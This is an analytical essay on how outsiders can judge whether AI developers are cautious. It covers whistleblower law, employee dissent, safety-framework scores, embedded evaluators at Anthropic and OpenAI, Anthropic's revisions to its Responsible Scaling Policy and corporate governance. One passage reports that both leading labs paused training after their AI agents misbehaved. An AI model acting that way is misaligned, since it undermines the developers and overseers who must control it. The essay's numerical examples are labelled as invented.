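The law also protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not seem to qualify, although concerns he raised with his managers might. Other California laws protect employees in any job who report legal violations.

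No federal whistleblower law covers AI employees in general. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect contractors and current and former employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Congress might also weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a federal package that would override state safety laws for the most advanced models, including California's, though an earlier draft included its own whistleblower protections.

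Even the broader federal bill, which would protect employees from retaliation, would not stop someone who resigned in protest from losing unvested equity, and no statute can remove the fear that dissent will help a worse company.

### How much weight dissent deserves

Dissenters can be wrong. A safety researcher who studies dangerous behaviour every day may know little about how close a rival is and so underestimate the risk of waiting. In a large company, somebody will object to almost any decision. If one employee in 1,000 would resign in protest each year even from a company that took every reasonable precaution, a company of 5,000 could expect five such resignations a year.

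The content of a complaint is better evidence than the number of complaints. OpenAI's directors could have checked Leike's claim about computing power against the company's records. Sharma's remark about values gave Anthropic's directors much less to investigate.

Public cases are also a biased sample. A researcher who objects, persuades her managers and stays has little reason to post about it. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested attracted far less attention than the resignations. Employees who stay silent out of fear are missing from the sample too. Dissent sometimes fails, but we can't estimate how often from the known cases.

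A defender of Karnofsky could add that a company as cautious as Magma would want its employees to object, because their objections would improve its decisions. Magma could let people who resign over safety keep the equity they would have earned that year. It could also attach employees' written objections to every release decision that goes to the board, and tell staff exactly what they may share with outside evaluators. Karnofsky's scenario leaves employees out, but it is compatible with all of these measures, so readers can fill the gap.

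Hirschman described a weakness of official dissent in his discussion of the Vietnam War. American officials who doubted the war became known as the resident doubters. Speaking up eased their consciences, while their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them. Magma could reduce this danger by giving a serious objection an automatic effect, such as a week's delay while someone outside the project examines it. The delay would have to be short, or one stubborn employee could use up the company's lead.

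## What counts as cautious, and how outsiders could tell

Most people who need to know whether an AI company is cautious, such as regulators, investors and job applicants, don't work there. A similar judgment is needed in Karnofsky's scenario, where Magma and IAIA share some sensitive findings only with cautious developers, so somebody has to decide which developers are cautious. Karnofsky noted that he hadn't settled what "cautious" should mean or how to tell who qualifies.

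### Intentions, losses and results

"Cautious" can mean at least three things. A company's leaders may sincerely intend to avoid a catastrophe. The company may be willing to give up revenue or part of its lead for safety when necessary. Or its conduct may actually lower the risk, compared with what it would have been if the company had acted differently or had never existed.

Sincere concern about catastrophe, willingness to accept losses for safety, and actual reduction of risk can each occur without the others. A chief executive might worry about catastrophe but decide every time that the release is too minor to delay. Her concern is sincere, but her company gives up nothing and makes nobody safer. At another company, the leaders might think such worries are nonsense, but a charter obliges them to spend a fifth of their revenue on safety, and they spend it on tests that could not detect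 a dangerous model. That company accepts losses without sincere concern or any useful result. A third company, interested only in profit, might guard its models closely to stop competitors from copying them. This also makes the models harder for terrorists to steal, so the company lowers the risk without meaning to and without hurting its business.

Real cases are harder to classify. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety tests, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, so it is good evidence that the company would accept a loss, but much weaker evidence that it lowered the risk. Amodei said it was "not totally clear-cut" whether he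 had been right.

A developer's sincerity about safety might even do harm. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". The article also reported that Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that people at Anthropic were genuinely concerned, but argued that by building AI anyway they made it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. If he is right, a sincere company could do more damage by its example than an openly reckless one.

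Karnofsky stipulates that Magma, the company in his scenario, is cautious in all three senses. It is a good actor in fact as well as in intention, so it would also accept losses when safety required them. Critics object that whether the world is safer with a given company in front depends on how cautious that company is, and Karnofsky assumes the answer before anyone has looked at the evidence. The objection leaves his conditional plan intact, but it does count against anyone who moves from "a cautious leader should stay ahead" to "this company should stay ahead" because its leaders are sincere, which is only part of what they need to show.

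A company also cannot settle whether it is cautious by examining its own motives. In his footnote on deploying a dangerous system as a last resort, Karnofsky warned that an actor might be "biased toward thinking the world is better off with them acting first". Sincere leaders can have this bias too, and may find it harder to notice because knowing that they mean well gives them less reason to suspect themselves. A company that decides to stay ahead for everyone's good makes a milder version of the same judgment, usually while thinking poorly of its rivals.

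### What words and acts reveal

Public statements of concern do little to help outsiders tell companies apart, because nearly every developer makes them. Dave Karpf, a critic who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nobody can read Amodei's essays neutrally. People who trust him see responsible leadership, while people who think he is a huckster see more salesmanship. Personal acquaintance is somewhat better evidence. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), O'Callahan vouched for the sincerity of everyone he knew who had signed the Pacing The Frontier petition for slower AI development. But he was vouching for their intentions, and most outsiders don't know any of the signatories.

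Outsiders can learn more from acts that cost a company money. Suppose that 30 out of 100 AI companies are cautious, meaning they would accept losses for safety, and that nobody can tell which ones. Suppose also that 60% of the cautious companies and 20% of the incautious ones would delay a profitable product for safety tests. Then 18 of the 30 cautious companies and 14 of the 70 incautious ones would delay. If outsiders know only that a company delayed, the chance that it is cautious is 18 in 32, or 56%, up from 30%.

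The size of the change depends on how much more often cautious companies would do the thing observed. The figures below are all invented.

| What outsiders observe | Cautious companies that would do it | Incautious companies that would do it | Chance that the company is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of concern | 100% | 95% | 31% |
| A costly delay | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| A delay that also brings good publicity | 60% | 50% | 34% |
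| No delay when one was needed | 40% | 80% | 18% |

An expensive act is therefore poor evidence of caution if incautious companies would also find it worth the money. Repeated acts help, but less than they seem to. A second costly delay would raise the probability that the company is cautious from 56% to 79% if the two delays were independent evidence, but a company that wanted a good reputation before selling its shares would have the same motive for both.

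Even a 56% chance that the leader is cautious may not be enough to justify helping it stay ahead. If helping a cautious leader would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and helping an incautious one would add 6, the help would be worthwhile only if the chance that the leader was cautious exceeded 60%.

A safety practice also becomes weaker evidence of caution as more companies adopt it. Anthropic hopes rivals will copy its safety practices, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If this works, the industry gets safer, but outsiders can no longer use the practice to tell a careful company from one that copied it to attract the same engineers.

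### Scores for written promises

Outsiders can compare companies by reading what they have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each of the 780 resulting scores with quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions.

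Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have nearly tripled their scores by copying one another. The gap was widest on governance, where the best existing commitments would have earned 75% and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

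These scores measure documents, and a company can write a good policy and ignore it, or be careful without writing much down. Stelling and colleagues list this problem and the subjectivity of scoring among their study's limitations. They also checked more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% applies to an old version.

Specific promises are still better evidence than general ones, because breaking them can have consequences. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider", which let a company do nothing without breaking its word. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, a small sum for a company as large as Anthropic. Damage to its reputation would probably be the larger penalty, but only if someone notices the violation.

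### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access, could notice whether a developer is acting cautiously. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would too. The two companies' arrangements differed. For METR's work at Anthropic, the comparison below relies on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). For Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, it relies on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

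| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Material for testing agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
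| Staff | Free to share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Only those OpenAI has authorized, though Apollo may suggest others |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR may say publicly whether they were justified | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |

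Apollo's terms make it harder for a worried employee to speak privately. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

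OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Transluce, Goodfire and the AI safety research group Nightingale. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, told the broadcaster that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

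Admitting outside evaluators is a useful sign of caution because it is riskier for a company with something to hide. The more the company controls what evaluators can see and publish, the weaker that sign is. By that standard, Anthropic's arrangement is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's, but both companies chose their own evaluators, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

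METR had already studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in a separate project that ended in late October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out a discrepancy between the public and private versions of an Anthropic document. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could read, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early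 warning threshold.

An outsider without access could not have learned that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public. METR's freedom to publish the disagreement also counts in Anthropic's favour. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

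That is a reasonable motive, and it resembles Magma's policy of selective sharing. As a result, readers who don't want to take Anthropic's word have to take METR's instead.

Karpf doubts that they should. Amodei pointed out that banks have supervisors working inside them, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expects voluntary evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He argues that either the AI industry's funders will pay the evaluators as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, or the evaluators will earn a fraction as much for similar work alongside those engineers and eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

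The question of pay has a partial answer. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it computing credits and access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. But METR's staff could leave to join Anthropic, and an evaluator whose access the company can withdraw has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Amodei now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would answer Karpf's point about compulsion if it also stopped companies from choosing their evaluators.

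### The postponed training run

Anthropic's clearest recent claim to have accepted a loss is that it postponed its next model's initial training from November 2026 to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if the work was not satisfactory by January.

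He also said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. That makes the delay better evidence of caution, because even a fairly careless company might stop after an embarrassing accident, while fewer would stop without one. Earlier in the year, both leading companies had paused some training after their AI agents misbehaved, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

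Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical that Anthropic's training delay shows leadership on safety. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its October filing for the sale of its shares. It presented the delay as an example of leadership on safety only after the shares began trading, and it released new products as usual in the meantime.

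But the filing also supports Anthropic's account. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records could check the dates.

How much the delay hurt Anthropic is harder to establish than the delay itself. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a major stock index was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. If they did, an incautious company could have profited from the same announcement, and the case would be closer to the 34% in the invented example than to the 56%. Anthropic probably sacrificed more by holding back Mythos for four months. Amodei estimated that this used up a significant part of a lead of several months, although a shortage of computing power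 may have contributed to that decision.

None of this establishes that the delay lowers the risk. That depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks and whether its competitors use them to catch up.

### Comparing companies and trusting them

Better evidence of Amodei's character would do little to persuade Karpf, who already believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. Karpf objects that commercial ambition predictably distorts good intentions, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they stop doing so. He wants government to set the pace of AI development, with real enforcement, whoever runs the leading company.

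The objection that a company benefits from the rules it proposes is weaker than the objection that it can revise its commitments. A rule can help the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer. But most of the acts that might reveal a company's caution are voluntary, so the company can later scale them back. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and by November OpenAI was offering something narrower.

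Amodei argues that Anthropic's record vindicates it, since the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act as it does. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

Imperfect evidence can still show differences between companies, such as a score of 34% versus one of 8%, or the fact that METR can see more at Anthropic than Apollo can at OpenAI. An engineer with offers from both companies only needs to compare them, and can reasonably use these facts to do so. But a government deciding whether to let a company test its own models needs to know whether the company is careful enough, and even the most cautious company in the industry might not meet that standard.

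## Commercial pressure on a cautious company

Even a cautious company would have to pay for the computers it trains its models on. Karnofsky assumes that Magma, his fictional company, has a lead and can spend 6 to 24 months of it on safety, but this assumption doesn't cover how Magma would fund itself during that time.

### How a delay threatens the next model

Training a leading AI model costs more than a young company can save from its profits, so the company raises money from investors and signs long contracts for computing power. Investors and suppliers agree because they expect its revenue to grow. Customers keep buying only while its products compare well with its rivals', so it has to keep releasing better ones. If it delays a release, revenue may fall short, and investors may offer less money or demand a larger share of the company. That would leave less money for the computing power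 its next model needs.

Sincere leaders face this pressure too. A chief executive who would give away her fortune still depends on customers who want the best product and lenders who want repayment. Investors may be less willing to fund her because of her sincerity, if they expect her to sacrifice their profits. And if she delays so often that her company falls behind, a company that delayed less will probably take the lead.

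A lead in Karnofsky's sense protects Magma from commercial pressure less than it seems to. It means only that no rival can soon deploy anything comparable to the system Magma is holding back. Customers choose among the products on sale, and a rival can overtake Magma's current product long before it matches the unreleased system.

Suppose Magma earns $5 billion a month, owes $5 billion a month for computing under fixed contracts, and has $30 billion in the bank. It holds back its new system and loses 8% of its remaining revenue to rivals each month. These figures are invented.

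| Length of delay | Revenue during the delay | Computing bills | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $22.6 billion | $30 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 12 months | $36.4 billion | $60 billion | $23.6 billion |
| 24 months | $49.7 billion | $120 billion | $70.3 billion |

Magma could pay for a 12-month delay but would run out of money in the 14th month, even if no rival came close to matching its new system for two years. It might last longer by showing the system to investors and borrowing against future sales, but the new investors would then be counting on a release.

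### The sums involved

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Fortune reported third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, the company's first in at least six quarters.

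Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than its rivals'. Growth of 47% in three months is still extraordinary, but the slowdown suggests that customers respond quickly to differences in model quality.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's account of the filing. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. An earlier draft of the prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes from The Wall Street Journal, included $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic paused for a year, it would still owe these companies for the computers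 it had reserved.

OpenAI's commitments were even larger relative to its revenue. In November 2025, Altman wrote publicly that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end that year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. The two companies may count commitments differently, and Altman's figures are a year older than Anthropic's, but both have made plans that work only if revenue keeps growing fast.

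By the end of June 2026, however, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could easily afford to postpone a training run by six weeks, as it did that autumn. For now, the pressure on Anthropic comes more from the growth it has promised to pay for than from the risk of bankruptcy. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a warning to investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If that reading is right, Anthropic has a commercial reason to reach a capability that its own safety policy treats as a danger sign.

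Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within a fortnight around the start of June, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. The warnings may still have been sincere, because a company that wants everyone to slow down but doesn't expect it to happen soon has reason to do all three.

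### The promise to pause

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best available test of how commercial pressure affects a company's safety commitments. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and it committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures.

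From the start, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version, from October 2024. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

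Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but many of the stronger ones it had planned for more capable models became recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

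Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it must assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors, including one to delay if it is clearly in the lead.

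| Version | Main changes | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; broader exception for rivals' conduct | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; Risk Reports and Roadmap | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
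| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's independent trust approves outside reviewers and can request reviews | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer employees see complete Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

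Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the research threshold in July. The threshold now counts a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress if automation plausibly caused much of it. It would not be met if AI only kept progress steady while other sources of improvement dried up, even if progress would have been half as fast without AI's help. Anthropic excludes this case because a steady trend may well stay steady, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration.

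Anthropic reached the threshold anyway. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the company warned in a November 2 filing that it might be getting close, then treated the threshold as met in an updated filing on November 10. Anthropic expected the next generations of models to speed up progress considerably, but it was not saying that its AI could already improve itself unaided.

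Under version 2.2, a finding like this would have required much stronger safeguards or a pause, unless Anthropic used its exception. Under version 3.4, it calls for closer monitoring of all AI development inside the company, ambitious security research, and an outside review of any Risk Report with important redactions. Anthropic promises to delay only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show it has contained the risk. OpenAI was about level with Anthropic, so the first condition was hard to meet. Anthropic then postponed its next training run, although the policy no longer clearly required it to.

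The share sale went ahead nine days after the second filing. The day before trading began, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, accused the company of using safety as an image to attract investors, staff and the public, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* reports.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

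The company also argued that the old policy gave it a bad incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the people making the judgment had a reason to find that it hadn't. The uncertain verdict on Opus 4.6 shows how much room for judgment there was. A company may admit dangers more honestly if its policy doesn't tie the admission to such measures. The November filing is some evidence that this happened, though Anthropic could make that admission more easily because so little followed from it.

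Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends it as correcting design flaws in what he had always regarded as a first attempt. He thinks nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding commitments wisely, and that the political will to slow AI down has fallen well short of his hopes. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this.

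Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate the danger it was adding. But they also think a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted others to act, and that no Risk Report would get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adopting the new disclosures.

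Mowshowitz thinks the main loss is trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he agrees that a company that won't keep a promise should say so in advance, but he argues that people had relied on this one and that breaking it does harm even if it was the right decision. He quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger telling a critic of the policy's first version that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka nonetheless thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

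The strength of this complaint depends on what "commitment" meant. The policy's text always allowed Anthropic to revise it, so the company did not break its literal terms. But employees defended the policy to outsiders as firmer than a statement of current plans, and Anthropic benefited when people accepted that. Anyone who relied on a similar promise from Magma would need to know who could change it and how quickly.

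### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other leading developers have also made their caution depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 both contain such clauses.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
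| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic clearly leads, or all relevant rivals can show that they have contained the risk | Must delay as needed until its own safeguards are good enough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May decide not to adopt some of its own |

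OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions. A rival must already have released the dangerous system, and OpenAI must check that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's reasoning is closer to Anthropic's in 2026, since Google DeepMind holds that its measures will protect society only if all relevant developers take similar ones.

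The policies also differ in what happens when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. The second version kept strict safeguards in force unless there was evidence that a rival was being careless, so uncertainty favoured waiting. Under version 3.4, the promises to delay apply only if there is strong evidence that Anthropic is ahead or that its rivals are being careful. Anthropic will often lack that evidence, so uncertainty now favours going ahead.

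Clauses like these can also trigger one another, because a company that lowers its safeguards in response to a rival may give that rival a reason to lower its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but it doesn't constrain the other company.

### What boards and trusts can block

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted unusual legal structures to protect their missions from investors. Each company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public mission and the interests of people the company affects. An ordinary board already has some freedom to accept lower profits for the company's long-term good, but this structure gives directors firmer legal protection if they choose safety over profit.

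Being a public benefit corporation doesn't force a company's directors to choose safety. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that no law requires an independent audit of whether such a company serves its mission. Shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the mission, but only if they own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, and there are few court cases to guide these suits. People who own no shares can't bring this kind of suit, although a catastrophe would affect them just as much.

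The structure may also make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's duty to humanity. A structure that effectively protects the mission would have this drawback, because investors would expect the mission to sometimes reduce their returns.

Anthropic's second device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace directors until the board was willing to do so.

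The trust's powers over a particular model are narrower. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. They need the trust's approval only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make Anthropic's contribution to the danger small. This is a useful safeguard, because a company is most likely to use that argument to disguise a commercial motive. But the board can change the policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

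Outsiders also can't tell how secure the trust is. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter before the share sale that let shareholders override the trust, but the agreement that governs the trust is secret. Mowshowitz concludes from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was also empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and gave Amodei, as chief executive, the deciding vote in a tie.

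Anthropic's seven co-founders have a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The share stops impatient investors from voting in directors who would cancel a delay, but it also stops worried investors from voting for a delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens their personal motive for speed without removing it, since a founder who plans to give away billions of dollars may still want to give more.

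OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more direct authority than Anthropic's trust, since its safety committee can halt a release and it can remove the company's directors. But when OpenAI restructured in 2025, the foundation received about a quarter of the company's equity, so its ability to fund charitable work rises and falls with the share price. Anthropic's trustees have no such conflict. CNA reports that in late September 2026, with this structure in place, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns, though there is no public evidence that the foundation had to insist on it.

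All these devices mainly limit what shareholders can do, but much of the pressure comes from customers, who can leave, and from suppliers, who have contracts. Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that carry almost no voting rights, yet the company owes each of them more than $100 billion. It would have to pay them even if its board were completely free, legally, to delay.

### Revenue as a means to safety

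A defender can reply that commercial success helps a cautious company make the world safer. Revenue pays for safety research, and only someone who has the most capable models can do research on them. Amodei argues that a company's good practices spread faster through the industry if it leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable.

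Funding safety work is a good reason for a careful company to want revenue, but not to want as much as possible. Anthropic's cash in June 2026 would have paid for a safety programme costing $2 billion a year for more than 60 years. Most of its spending goes towards staying at the frontier, so the safety argument for more revenue depends on how much being at the frontier improves safety. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would tie safety work to the company's success, and breaking it would be easy to detect.

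The argument that stopping alone hands the lead to others is stronger, at least against a long pause when rivals are close behind and less careful. It has less force against a pause of a few weeks. A company could also make this argument at almost any time, because it can nearly always name a worse competitor. Mowshowitz fears that it will become a "basically universal excuse" to continue whatever the risk. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, then by its own logic it must push harder for regulation than it has.

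### Telling revision from erosion

A company can change a safety policy because it has learned something or because the policy has become expensive, and its leaders may not know which reason moved them. The timing of a change can suggest the reason. Anthropic exempted sophisticated insiders from its security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. It had a substantive reason, since the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, not from a few employees stealing one. People also tend to find the faults in a rule when they first have to apply it, so a late change doesn't prove bad faith.

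Since 2023, Anthropic has mostly relaxed its rules about when it must stop and tightened its rules about what it must disclose. This pattern fits commercial pressure, because disclosure costs less than stopping. If the company were only correcting errors, some corrections should have made its obligations more expensive. But the pattern also fits Anthropic's view that it overestimated what one company could achieve by itself.

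Anthropic has so far kept to much of what replaced its old promise. It published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and METR publicly disputed part of it. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal nearly three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. These are real achievements, but they didn't require Anthropic to give up much revenue. Mowshowitz has set a harder test. He will say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important to do so.

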